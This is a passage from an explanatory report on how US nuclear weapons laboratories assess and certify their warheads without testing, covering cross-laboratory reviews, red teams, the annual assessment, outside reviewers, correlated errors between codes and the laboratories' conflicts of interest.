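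A transfer like this gives the second laboratory a strong reason to be thorough, since its director will be responsible for the weapon. But transfers can happen only rarely, and the original designers then review a weapon they once vouched for. Livermore has since done much of its work on the W80, including the W80-4 for the Air Force. It reports that the NNSA chose it in early 2025 to design the W80-5 for a new sea-launched cruise missile (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

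### The yearly review, step by step

The two laboratory directors and the NNSA started the present arrangement, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, in 2008. The director responsible for a weapon asks the other laboratory to examine particular issues of safety, reliability or effectiveness. A team there builds its own model of the weapon, runs its own codes and compares the results with the requirements. The team reports directly to the director who asked. That director considers the report alongside the design team's response before writing the yearly letter on the state of the weapons.

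Congress later authorised and funded the process. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, the reviewing teams must have access to all the data from inspections and underground tests, make independent calculations and pursue their own experiments. However, the law says only that the NNSA's administrator "may" establish these teams, so an administrator could legally end the cross-laboratory review. By contrast, it says that each director "shall" use a red team, a separate group appointed to challenge the assessments.

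*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes the review calendar from the Los Alamos side. Four Livermore teams assess the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. In April they give a preliminary report to the Los Alamos staff who work on each weapon, in July they report to the deputy director for weapons, and in August they brief the director. The director must sign the yearly letter by 30 September and relies on the briefings because the teams' written reports do not arrive until December.

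The weapon's own staff see the findings first, so they can correct a reviewer who has misunderstood the design. They also have about four months to argue a reviewer out of a criticism before the director hears it. Outsiders cannot see how often findings change between April and August, or why.

The reviews have continued. In *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018), Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, described hearing from both Livermore's teams and his red team that summer. The two laboratories also formally reviewed each other's weapons as part of the thirtieth annual assessment, which Livermore completed in fiscal year 2025.

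The National Academies committee thought the process worked partly because little was at stake. The report goes to one director and decides no budget, so the two teams can criticize each other more freely. Current and former directors told the committee that the process succeeds because neither laboratory wins or loses. Miller, who ran Livermore when the process began, recalls that the reviewers had done independent work and offered other views of the data, experiments and calculations. He found every step "extremely intense". His account is first-hand, but he helped to set up the process he is endorsing.

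### What the reviews have found

Congress ordered the 2015 study, and every member of its committee held a security clearance. The committee asked each laboratory to count its reviews and learned that each takes part in about 800 a year on weapons or weapon science. About half are internal, and the rest include people from another weapons laboratory or from outside the weapons complex. These figures are rough because the laboratories used different counting rules. The reviews range from casual consultations to carefully managed examinations of high-stakes work.

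Los Alamos and Livermore used fundamentally different approaches to plutonium's equation of state, and for a long time their results differed. Each laboratory's scientists had reason to believe their own version, but the disagreement meant that at least one was wrong. They examined in detail where each approach did and did not fit the measurements, settled some of the long-standing differences, and reduced the uncertainty in simulations at both laboratories.

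Some of the most striking contributions came from people who had not worked on weapon systems. Sandia staff had made a mathematical error in their analysis of a safety signal in a warhead's arming, fuzing and firing system. Several in-house reviews missed it, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment caught it, and the Air Force made changes to deal with the problem. In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel suggested a method for studying it that both laboratories adopted.

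The committee concluded that reviewers who are all insiders may be too close to the technology to notice subtle weaknesses. It found that Sandia, which has no American counterpart, only occasionally brought in outside experts to review its components. The two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, can review each other, but apart from the reviews for the yearly assessment and for refurbishments, they had no written guidance on when to hold a review, who should take part or what to do about its findings.

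A good review also has to persuade the people who would act on it. Reviewers at Sandia once found that a component was deteriorating, but their results were not solid enough to convince the production team to pay for a full repair. The Air Force and Navy have also declined some recommended changes, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

Overall, the committee called the reviews "healthy and robust", although it found few that had led to a major change of course. It suggested that the laboratories' teams are usually right the first time, and that much of the benefit comes before the review, when designers recalculate everything they are about to present and notice their own mistakes. Both explanations are plausible, but reviews would also rarely lead to major changes if reviewers were missing problems.

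The committee also searched for problems that the reviews had missed and found no clear example, which is weak evidence that there were none. Inspectors may find a corroded part that the reviewers overlooked, but an error in both laboratories' physics might be detectable only in a nuclear explosion. The committee relied on each laboratory to choose the speakers, and senior managers from all three laboratories attended the meetings.

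### A contest that left bad feeling

Reis and colleagues explain that stewardship required the laboratories to give up the aggressive competition of the Cold War. Some of that competition returned in the mid-2000s, when Los Alamos and Livermore, each working with a branch of Sandia, produced rival designs for the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The NNSA was to choose between them.

Each team criticised the other's design in a large meeting, in front of its own managers and officials from the NNSA and the Department of Defense. The criticism led to substantial improvements in both designs, but the designers had no chance to answer it among themselves before their sponsors and future customers heard it. The National Academies committee found that the episode had caused lasting resentment at the two laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that still existed in 2015.

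On 2 March 2007 the NNSA chose Livermore's design. Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* describes it as more cautious and previously tested, and the Los Alamos design as more creative but untested. Congress cancelled the programme before either team could build a prototype, so neither learned whether a factory could make its warhead. The committee recommended that in future contests scientists from the two laboratories review each other's designs, and have time to respond, before officials see the results.

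The two laboratories brought the same expertise and rivalry to the contest and the yearly reviews, but they reacted very differently in each. The audience and the prize probably account for most of the difference. Privacy helps reviewers to be frank, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing how frank they were.

### When two models agree

The case for separate codes is that no single one represents a nuclear explosion perfectly. If teams using different assumptions and numerical methods reach similar answers, those answers probably don't come from a quirk of one team's code. Scientists at both laboratories therefore tend to trust results they agree on. Agreement deserves less trust if the teams are likely to make the same mistakes.

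Suppose that each of two teams misses 10 per cent of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same flaw 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 for independent teams and 1 for teams that always miss the same things, the chance that both miss a flaw is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is each team's miss rate. With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5 per cent.

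Out of 1,000 flaws, the first team misses 100. An independent second team catches 90 of those, but a team whose errors correlate with the first team's at 0.5 catches only 45. The correlated team still finds 90 per cent of all flaws, but more of them are ones the first team has already found. A fully independent reviewer who missed 55 per cent of all flaws would be just as useful, which is one reason a mathematician from outside the weapons programme can be worth inviting.

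The correlation also makes a second clean report less informative. If a weapon has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw and the teams never raise false alarms, one clean report lowers that chance to 1.1 per cent. A second lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the teams' errors are independent, but only to 0.6 per cent if their errors correlate at 0.5.

The earlier example of the cooling coffee shows how separately written codes can share a mistake and agree on a wrong answer. Two modellers both forget evaporation, so their simulated coffee cools more slowly than the real coffee. To correct this, one increases the heat loss through the walls of the mug, and the other increases it through the base. Both simulations now match every measurement on an open mug. With a lid on the mug, both still give 47 °C after twenty minutes, while the real coffee is at 60 °C.

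Suppose the second modeller had instead guessed that the extra heat was escaping into the air above the coffee, and assumed that a lid would stop it. The two simulations would still match all the old measurements, but they would differ by 13 degrees for the covered mug. Seeing that disagreement, both modellers would know to recheck their assumptions before anyone had covered a real mug. Having two codes is most useful when they explain the same data in different ways and are compared under conditions the data don't cover.

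Philosophers of science have debated the same problem in climate research, where many groups run their own models and often reach similar results. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker examined several arguments that such agreement should increase confidence. She argued that they depend on conditions the models of the time had not been shown to meet, though she did not claim that the shared predictions were false. For example, agreement would carry more weight if the models covered the range of plausible ways to represent the climate, but research groups build the models they can and often use similar ideas. It would also carry more weight if models that agreed on predictions of the same kind had usually been right.

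Weapon scientists can partly meet that last condition. They cannot compare their codes with a new nuclear explosion, but both laboratories use the subcritical experiments in Nevada and the laser at Livermore. The two could record separate predictions before each experiment, then count how often their predictions agreed but were wrong. After enough experiments, this would give a rough estimate of how correlated their errors are. It would not cover the stages of an explosion that no experiment reproduces, such as boosting in a full-size primary.

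### What wears independence down

The two laboratories check their codes against the same nuclear tests. Miller acknowledges there may be several assessments of the stockpile but "only one set of data". Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* describes a classified library with tens of millions of records, many of which exist nowhere else. Kevin Smale, who coordinates the laboratory's yearly assessment, says the work starts from this library each time. The reviewers need these records, and the law rightly gives them access. But if a figure in the archive is wrong, both laboratories may calibrate their codes to it, and neither can check its codes against tests that were never run.

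A shared method has a similar drawback. Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted both laboratories to calculate margins and uncertainties the same way, so that each could judge the other's weapons by explicit measures. This makes reviews easier to follow, but it also makes both teams more likely to look at the same gates and neglect the same failures.

Resolving a disagreement can also reduce independence. When the laboratories settled their differences over plutonium, each gained a more accurate account, and the risk of error fell. But any error that remains in the part they now agree on is more likely to be in both codes, so comparing their results is less likely to reveal it. The laboratories should still settle such differences when the measurements allow it, but settling them merely to present a common answer would weaken this check without making either code more accurate.

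People and software also move between the laboratories. The 2015 study reported that some observers were concerned about the movement of staff and managers, and about the Energy Department encouraging the laboratories to share codes and methods of analysis. Michael Anastasio, for example, signed the certification of the refurbished W76 as director of Los Alamos, according to Sandia LabNews, and a U.S. House of Representatives witness list later described him as director emeritus of both laboratories. A scientist who has worked at both may understand the other laboratory's methods better, but may also carry assumptions from one to the other. The committee asked the directors to watch who sits on review panels and to maintain separate design capabilities that use different approaches.

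Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia shared Livermore's Sierra supercomputer equally but have kept their weapon codes separate, according to *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (Bartman, 2023), an article for Los Alamos's magazine. Mark Herrmann, who ran weapon physics and design at Livermore, said they had made "a very explicit decision" to do so. Sharing a computer does little harm to the independence of their reviews if the codes use different physics and numerical methods. Since then the NNSA has opened a central classified computing hub, with Livermore as its main data centre, to speed up joint design work. The hub will make it easier for the laboratories to share models as well as computers.

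Herrmann also said that each laboratory developed expertise in every area during the Cold War, but that the two now need to specialize in different areas and invest in facilities that serve both. Specializing saves money, but a laboratory that gives up an area can no longer review the other's work in it as a peer. Los Alamos will also supply the detonators and plutonium pits for Livermore's W87-1, so it will be reviewing a warhead that contains parts it made.

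Both laboratories are also losing the people who saw tests contradict their predictions. In 2015 the National Academies committee expected that within about a decade no staff would have hands-on experience of designing or testing nuclear weapons. It urged the laboratories to write down how the best reviews work before those people left. Their successors at both laboratories have learned about failed designs from the same incomplete archive.

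## The annual assessment, red teams and cleared outsiders

A director weighs several opinions, including the other laboratory's review, before writing to the President about the weapons. The letter is part of the annual assessment, which covers whether each type of weapon still meets the standards it met when the laboratories certified it, and whether a nuclear test is needed to settle a doubt. A type stays certified until officials decertify or retire it, GAO explains, so the laboratories don't recertify it each year.

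When President Clinton ordered the yearly reports in 1995, he also said he would be prepared to leave the proposed test ban treaty if the secretaries of energy and defense told him a test was critical. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, but Congress later wrote the reports into law. GAO's staff read the reports from the 2005 and 2006 assessments and interviewed people who wrote and received them. Each assessment took about 14 months, so the laboratories began the next one before the President had received the reports from the last.

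### From the warhead to the President

The staff responsible for each weapon first write a technical report on whether the weapon still meets its requirements, such as yield. They draw on inspections, experiments, simulations and estimates of margins and uncertainties. Los Alamos National Laboratory says its assessment is about 100 pages long and has more than 1,000 contributors.

Sandia's engineers also combine the reliability of the non-nuclear parts with the design laboratory's assessment of the nuclear explosive package into a single probability that the weapon will work. Strategic Command, the military headquarters that prepares nuclear war plans, uses this figure. A year before it described the calculation, GAO reported the Science Council's objection that nobody had a method for turning the margins into an overall probability. The nuclear part of the figure therefore probably depends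 a good deal on expert judgement.

The technical reports go through three to five drafts. Scientists at the other laboratories, NNSA officials and joint groups of military and laboratory staff comment on them. The NNSA tells the laboratories not to use the reports to promote particular upgrades or facilities.

Since 2003 each director has also had to appoint a red team, which must include experts from both of the other laboratories. The team challenges the technical reports and any independent evaluation by the other design laboratory. In the system GAO studied, red team members could interview employees without telling management first. Some were retired, which laboratory officials thought made them more independent. But they had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or gather data, so they could not test the designers' results themselves.

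The red team reports to the director, who must include a "concise summary" of its findings in the report to the President. The President therefore reads the red team's criticism in the director's words. At Los Alamos the findings went only to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely with their staff.

Each of the three directors writes a separate report by 1 December. The U.S. Code requires them to state whether any nuclear test is necessary and, if so, why nothing else would resolve the problem. They must also identify tests that are unnecessary but might be useful, and disclose anything that makes it harder for them to judge the weapons accurately. The public hears that no test is necessary, but not whether a director thought one would be useful.

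The head of Strategic Command also reports on whether the weapons can do their military job and what could replace a faulty one. Most of the commander's technical advice comes from the Stockpile Assessment Team, a panel of mostly retired laboratory staff and officers. The panel holds a week-long conference, usually in June, where everyone involved in the assessment discusses each weapon. It then reports how confident it is in each type, whether a test is warranted and where it disagrees with the laboratories. The panel's report goes to both departments as well as the commander, so the departments don't have to rely on the commander's summary of its objections.

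The panel is experienced but has to rely on what others present to it. The National Academies committee that studied peer review in 2015 found that the panel's review lacked the technical depth of a true peer review, but the committee knew of no other standing technical review of a weapon. Committee members who had been associated with the panel thought its work very valuable, though their opinion, while informed, was hardly detached.

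The Department of Defense, which fields the weapons, also decides whether the panel continues. In a 2025 memo, *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members*, the defense secretary asked for recommendations on whether to keep, merge or end the department's advisory committees. The department renewed Strategic Command's advisory group, to which the panel belongs, in May 2026. PolicyRisk's *Department of War Lives On* (2026) gives the group's budget as about $400,000 a year. The group can close its meetings to the public, and Inside Defense reported one such closed meeting, a two-day session on the stockpile.

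All the reports go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, which prepares a package for the secretaries. The secretaries may add comments and conclusions, but they must give the President every report "without change" by 1 February. The President may also comment and must send everything to Congress by 15 March. If the President misses that deadline, the directors and the commander must brief the defence committees by 30 March. These rules stop officials from editing a director's warning or withholding it for long. But the law also requires the whole package to be "in classified form only", so there is no public version.

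The Council's staff took more than five months to summarize the reports. Some laboratory and NNSA officials doubted that the summary was worth the time, but congressional staff used it to compare conclusions from year to year. In the 2005 summary, the Council reported that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the directors and the commander disagreed about the long-term need for tests. This is good evidence that the process did not force everyone to agree. The disagreements are public because GAO described them in an unclassified report, though it did not reveal which official took which side.

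The directors have some legal protection when they disagree with their superiors. The U.S. Code's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability* bars anyone from punishing or constraining a director for giving the President, the National Security Council or Congress a professional view of the weapons. It gives the same protection to members of the Nuclear Weapons Council and heads of the production plants, but doesn't mention designers or red team members, so scientists with concerns still depend on a director being willing to listen.

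### What happens when inspectors find a fault

If the yearly inspections and flight tests reveal a problem that might affect safety or reliability, the laboratories can open a "significant finding investigation" to establish the cause, how many weapons have the fault and how much it matters. The directors must summarise the significant investigations in their yearly reports.

If a weapon has a problem, the laboratories can replace the faulty part, refurbish the weapon or retire the affected units, and the military can accept an exception to one of its requirements. Officials told GAO they would consider all of these options before recommending a nuclear test. If a test became urgent, they would tell the President at once instead of waiting for the annual report. Preparing a test could take 18 months or more.

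The investigations depend on inspectors completing their work. When GAO studied the process, limited capacity at the Pantex plant had contributed to a backlog of inspections. NNSA officials acknowledged that such backlogs affected the laboratories' ability to make a complete assessment.

Outsiders learn little about individual faults. The deteriorating component that Sandia's reviewers failed to get fully repaired seems to have been the igniter for the rocket motor that spins a B61 bomb as it falls. JASON's unclassified summaries document the ageing of plutonium much better, but the public still can't see what the research found about any particular weapon's margin.

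### Reviewers from outside the laboratories

A cleared outsider is a reviewer who can see secrets but doesn't work for the organisation under review. Examples include GAO's investigators, JASON and the committees of the National Academies, though they differ in who controls their work.

JASON's scientists, many of them university professors, choose the group's members. Government agencies commission and pay for its studies through the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor. For its 2026 study of plutonium, JASON relied on information from the laboratories, a military requirements document and reports by the NNSA's advisory committee. The NNSA controlled who could read the finished study.

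The agency has used that control in very different ways. When the NNSA sent Congress JASON's letter on ageing pits in 2020, it enclosed responses from Los Alamos and Livermore and a report by another advisory committee, so readers could compare the reviewers' concerns with the laboratories' answers. When it released JASON's 2026 summary in response to a Freedom of Information Act request, it at first blanked out the whole text, although the document was marked unclassified. SRS Watch, a campaign group, says that members of Congress had also asked for the summary, without success.

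In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing science that went against its programme. The agency published the text in August, a few weeks after redacting it, so secrecy about weapon design cannot explain the redaction. The text contained no weapon data but weakened one argument for making new pits quickly. That fits Spaulding's suspicion, although an official may have applied the exemption for internal deliberations too broadly.

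Another dispute concerns access to an internal review of pit production. Liang reports that the deputy energy secretary, James Danly, ordered the review in August 2025 and that Congress later told the NNSA to hand over a copy. In July 2026 the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico sued to obtain it.

The National Academies appoints its own committees and publishes their reports, sometimes with classified appendices. The public has learned far more from these reports than from official announcements, including that the laboratories had poorly documented codes and incomplete lists of performance gates, and still needed to calibrate their simulations. Readers can follow a committee's reasoning but often can't check the facts behind it.

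Congress created a more specialised panel in its defence law for fiscal year 1999. Its chairman, John Foster, had directed Livermore in the 1960s and then run the Pentagon's research. *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999) lists four other members: Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos; Sydell Gold; Stephen Guidice; and James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary. By von Hippel's account, Schlesinger had spoken in favour of testing at O'Leary's 1993 meeting.

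The Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile reported to the armed services committees and the two secretaries in 1999, 2001 and 2002. In its last report, the panel recalled having found a "disturbing gap" between the policy that a reliable stockpile was a supreme national interest and what the government did to support it. Foster also testified in June 2001 (House Special Oversight Panel on Department of Energy, *Management of the National Nuclear Security Administration*, 2001). Few outside reviewers have had so much experience or such direct access to Congress, but two of the panel's five members had once run the laboratories they were examining.

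### Who is independent, and who can be heard

A reviewer is useful to the public only if they are free to disagree, know enough to spot an error, see the relevant evidence and can reach someone with the power to act. The table compares the reviewers on these points.

| Reviewer | Independence | Competence | Access | Power to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other design laboratory | Separate codes and managers, but shared data and methods | Very high | All test and inspection data, with its own calculations | Reports to the responsible director |
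| Red team | The director under review appoints it, with members from all three laboratories | High | Staff and reports, but no experiments of its own | Director must summarise its findings for the President |
| Strategic Command's panel | Advises the weapons' user, and many members are former laboratory staff | High, but its review has less depth | Mainly briefings | Reports to the commander and both departments |
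| JASON | Chooses its own members, but agencies fund its studies | Strong in physics, with less experience of weapon design | Classified information from the laboratories | Depends on the sponsor for publication |
| National Academies | Appoints its own committees | Varies with the committee | Classified briefings, with speakers the laboratories choose | Publishes its conclusions |
| Foster panel | Created by Congress, but included two former laboratory directors | Very high | Classified data, by Miller's account | Reported to Congress and both secretaries |

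The reviewers who know most about weapon design learned it at the laboratories, and the others need the laboratories to explain the evidence. Livermore can run its own simulation of a Los Alamos warhead, but it can't tell the public what it found. The National Academies, which can publish its conclusions, has no weapon codes of its own.

Bringing the groups together helps only if they have different blind spots. Suppose a warhead has a serious flaw and each annual assessment has a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If the assessments were independent, thirty of them would have a 96 per cent chance of finding it. But they use much the same archive, codes and staff. If a flaw escapes notice for a reason that never changes, the thirtieth assessment is no more likely to find it than the first. A long run of reports that no test is necessary is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

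### Miller's warning

Miller worries about overconfidence at the laboratories even though he considers the annual process "extensive and robust". He asks whether the people who judge the stockpile understand what they know and what they don't. He sees separate risks in the fragile factories that make weapon parts and in the laboratories' declining experience with major changes to warheads.

Some statements from the laboratories admit uncertainty. In 2021 Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said of forty-year-old pits that "we also can't prove that they will work," according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026). But he was arguing for making new pits immediately, so it's hard to tell from this how readily he would admit doubt when it didn't help his case.

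Miller wants the government to require an external review of the three risks and how each relates to nuclear testing. He calls a 1999 study the most recent of its kind, but that was the Foster panel's first report, and the panel kept reporting until 2002. Since then the National Academies has examined the laboratories' methods, codes and peer reviews, but in separate, narrower studies. A panel like Foster's would be hard to assemble now, because few people with comparable experience of nuclear tests are left, and most of them have spent their careers at the laboratories.

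The panel could, however, measure overconfidence without judging any warhead. It could use the same advance predictions that would show whether Los Alamos and Livermore make the same errors. If designers gave each prediction for a subcritical experiment as a range they were 90 per cent sure of, about eighteen of twenty results should fall inside their ranges. If that confidence were justified and the experiments were independent, the chance of fourteen or fewer results falling inside would be only about 1 per cent. The reviewers could probably publish the number that fell inside without revealing what the experiments had measured.

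## Conflicts of interest when laboratories certify their own weapons

Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design the country's warheads, judge whether they still work and depend on the money Congress provides for maintaining them. Weapons programmes made up 79 per cent of the funding that the Energy Department requested for Los Alamos for 2005. The Navy can't detonate a warhead to check what the laboratories have told it. Critics have long argued that this conflict of interest distorts the laboratories' advice, but they disagree about the direction.

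### Two opposite accusations

Disarmament groups accuse the laboratories of exaggerating problems to win money. Robert Civiak, a physicist who oversaw the stewardship budget at the White House until 1999, made this case for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs in *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2006). He argued that the laboratories had found a new justification whenever the old one failed, citing first the Soviet threat, then the need for tests, then stewardship, and finally the replacement warhead. Livermore had more than 4,200 people in weapons research and development in 2003, the most in its history, although the government claimed to be developing no new weapons.

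Civiak quotes the House Appropriations Committee, which wrote that the laboratories were under pressure to preserve the role of their weapons "in order to justify increasing budgets". In 2005 Congress tried to limit the replacement warhead to designs "validated by past nuclear tests". Because the details of those tests are secret, Civiak expected the laboratories to interpret the limit themselves, acting as "the performers, the judge, and the jury".

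Mark Schneider, who wants the United States to resume testing, makes the opposite accusation. He thinks reliability has declined without tests and that certification no longer reveals such problems. Miller quotes his charge that "vested interests have developed at the labs", which Schneider thinks have come to depend on a costly substitute for testing.

Both critics rely on the laboratories' own judgements when it suits their case. Civiak cites the yearly assessments and official reports that rated the nuclear components 100 per cent reliable to argue that the weapons work. Schneider points to old faults that Livermore described to Congress in 1987 as evidence of trouble. Whether this selective trust is reasonable depends on what the laboratories stood to gain from each statement.

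### Which way the incentives push

During the Cold War, the laboratories' funding gave them a reason to say that tests were necessary. Gusterson, the anthropologist who studied Livermore, describes nuclear tests, not weapons, as the laboratory's main product. The laboratories now get their money from stewardship, and tests would compete with it for funding. Miller calculates that the 1985 testing budget would be about $1.65 billion in today's money, half the NNSA's current budget for research, testing and engineering. He warns that a return to testing would "decimate the existing program". Miller is arguing against testing, but his warning also shows what the laboratories could lose if they asked for tests.

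The laboratories now get the most money when they say that the weapons have problems serious enough to need research but not too serious for research to solve. They have said roughly this since the mid-1990s. Honest scientists would say the same if it were true, so an outsider can't tell from the statement alone whether money influenced it.

A director's reputation and career are stronger reasons to offer reassurance about a weapon. A director who asked for a test would cast doubt on a weapon that earlier directors had vouched for and leave the President with a decision that Miller calls "politically treacherous".

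Contract fees can encourage a laboratory to delay bad news. The NNSA grades the contractor that runs each laboratory, and the grade helps to set its fee. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Background on the Quality of Nuclear Weapons Programs at LANL*, published in August 2004, examined the 2003 appraisal of Los Alamos, which the University of California then ran. The NNSA rated its mission work "excellent", although the laboratory had postponed four implosion experiments for the refurbishment of the W76 submarine warhead. The NNSA also complained that Los Alamos had disclosed the incorrect voltage testing of parts for a new X-ray accelerator only after the agency accepted the machine. Nuclear Watch opposed the university's management and selected the faults it reported. The accelerator case concerned equipment rather than a warhead, but it is a documented example of a laboratory failing to give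 its sponsor bad news in time.

These invented numbers show how each kind of bias affects what an outsider should believe. Suppose one warhead type in ten has a serious fault. A laboratory that profits from finding problems reports 90 per cent of real faults but raises false alarms about 30 per cent of sound types. A quarter of its alarms are correct, and a clean report leaves a 1.6 per cent chance of a fault. A laboratory that profits from reassuring people reports half of the real faults and raises false alarms about 1 per cent of sound types. About 85 per cent of its alarms are correct, but a clean report leaves a 5.3 per cent chance of a fault.

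Statements that go against a laboratory's interest deserve the most trust. If Civiak is right that the laboratories profit from problems, he can believe them without contradicting himself when they say the weapons work. Schneider's argument from the 1987 faults is weaker, because the laboratories wanted to keep testing then and so had good reason to publicise faults.

### Two reports from Livermore in 1987

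In March 1987 six members of Congress, including Les Aspin and Edward Kennedy, wrote to Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, asking him to let Ray Kidder study whether past faults showed that the country needed nuclear tests to find or correct problems in the stockpile, or whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and the remanufacture of old weapons would be enough. Kidder was a Livermore physicist who later argued at O'Leary's meeting against testing. Batzel agreed and promised Kidder the relevant material. He also announced that Miller, then in charge of Livermore's weapons work, would write a separate report.

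Livermore issued both reports that October. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) reported that a third of the weapon designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, a test had revealed the problem. They thought inspection and remanufacture might work for a while, until the designers' judgement declined for lack of tests. Based on the pause in testing from 1958 to 1961, they thought that could take as little as three to five years.

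They also argued that nobody could make an exact copy of an old warhead. Materials vary between batches, suppliers close, and workers fill gaps in the specifications with unwritten knowledge. Their best evidence came from two recently manufactured weapons, the W68 missile warhead and the W84 cruise missile warhead. Both gave lower yields in tests than experienced designers had predicted, and Livermore could not explain why.

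Kidder disagreed. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, he reviewed the problems of 14 designs that supporters of testing had often cited, and concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the 1987 stockpile. He thought the existing weapons were robust enough for the country to trust remanufactured copies without nuclear tests. The disagreement was mainly about whether past faults were a guide to the reliability of current weapons, a matter of judgement that access to classified information did not settle.

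The official answer was better for Livermore's funding than Kidder's. Miller and colleagues recommended more nuclear tests, larger facilities for implosion experiments, a new fusion facility and better computers. Kidder also asked for funding, for a programme to prepare the country to manage without tests, but his advice would have ended the laboratory's main activity.

Miller and colleagues said their technical points had independent support from a committee that had spent many days at both design laboratories. But the committee advised the president of the University of California, which ran both laboratories, so its independence was limited. The Energy Department, which sponsored the laboratories, had also taken sides. In January 1987 its two most senior weapons officials sat on a panel at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which published the discussion in *Why the U.S.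 Must Test Nuclear Weapons* (Heatherly 1987).

Kidder's view of the old faults has held up better than the prediction that designers' judgement would soon decline. Miller now writes that many of the problems described in 1987 arose early in the development of the modern stockpile and are "extremely unlikely" to matter today. The laboratories have gone 34 years without a test and still report that none is necessary, but they are judging their own skill, with tools that did not exist in 1987. The warning about copies still looks sound. In May 2009 the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that a project to replace thousands of ageing parts in the W76 had run into serious technical problems.

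Gusterson was struck by how quickly Livermore's staff went from insisting that tests were essential to agreeing that they were not. Miller attributes his own change of mind to thirty years of better experiments and computing. The laboratories' funding changed over the same period, so the timing also fits a financial explanation. But in 1993, before the new tools existed, one director had offered to accept an end to testing in return for equal funding.

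Kidder's record is easier to interpret, because he went on to oppose stewardship as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder* lists a 1997 *Nature* article in which he found serious flaws in the government's plans and recommended remanufacturing proven weapons instead. He had now opposed the laboratories' financial interest both when they wanted tests and when they wanted new machines. He could still be wrong, but his views are hard to attribute to his employer's budget.

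### The dispute over the W76

Former insiders said that the W76 warhead might not work, and officials defended it. Los Alamos had designed the W76 in the early 1970s to be small and light enough for a submarine missile to carry several. By 2005 it made up about 1,500 of the 5,000 active US warheads, according to the New York Times article *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* (Broad, 2005).

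The doubts concerned the case that traps the primary's x-rays so they can set off the secondary. Los Alamos had made the case unusually thin to save weight. Richard Morse, a physicist who had led work on advanced weapon concepts there, had studied how turbulence can spoil laser fusion. He found that tiny variations in a case could start such turbulence. When he returned to Los Alamos in 1996 and joined the review of the W76, he argued that its case would probably fail before the secondary ignited. Morse told Broad that the review soon "disinvited" him, and he moved to Sandia.

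Morse raised the question again in 2003. In March 2004 he and three other critics, all current or former Los Alamos scientists, put their case at a secret meeting with the laboratory and federal officials, including Everet Beckner, who oversaw the arsenal for the NNSA. Morse called the meeting "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and said the officials had not been candid. Beckner said that the meeting and later analyses had left him with "high confidence" that the W76 was a good design and would work.

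Lewis (2005) notes in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* that John Fleck of the Albuquerque Journal reported the dispute before the New York Times did. Within days of the first reports in New Mexico, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on the "technical challenges" of understanding how such cases behave. In public, officials denied any problem and pointed to the weapon's successful explosions in Nevada.

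Those explosions are the best evidence against Morse, because a design with a fatal flaw should have failed. But the W68 and W84 had shown that weapons from a production line could perform worse than designers expected. Broad does not report whether the Nevada tests included production W76s or how many there were. The critics' calculations and the officials' analyses are secret, so outsiders can't judge whether Morse found a real flaw.

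The incentives were mixed. Los Alamos had a reputation to protect, and the government was planning to spend more than $2 billion on refurbishing the warhead. But Lewis observed that doubts about the W76 could help anyone who wanted new tests or new warheads. Beckner told Broad that the W76 was "the one we worry about the most" and a candidate for redesign, while also expressing high confidence in it. Both statements can be true, since a weapon can work with little margin, but together they supported continued spending.

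In February 2009 the NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76 warhead, a claim that outsiders could check. According to Arms Control Wonk's *W76 Problems Seem Overblown* (2009), that warhead was apparently still in pieces at the Pantex plant in June. The post calls it misleading to draw wider conclusions about stewardship from this, and the false claim was about a delivery, not whether the weapon would work. But the episode shows that the NNSA could announce a success before it had happened.

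### The replies and the shared sponsor

Miller's main reply to the charge of vested interests is that no laboratory judges a weapon alone. The other design laboratory also examines it, and has little reason to protect a competitor's warhead. Livermore helped to review the W76 when Morse first raised his doubts, and Beckner said the joint review found it "a pretty good weapon". That is better evidence than Los Alamos's own opinion, although it comes from an official who was defending the warhead. Peer review is a weaker check on spending, because Livermore may gain by exposing a bad Los Alamos warhead but not by showing that both laboratories do more research than the stockpile needs.

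Each director must also personally sign the letter to the President, which gives the director a reason to ask hard questions. But a fault that only a nuclear explosion could reveal would probably stay hidden until long after the director had retired, so the director is unlikely to be penalized for missing it.

Strategic Command's panel has a more useful incentive because the military needs working warheads and does not depend on the laboratories' budgets. The panel is best placed to resist the concealment that Schneider fears, although many of its members used to work at the laboratories.

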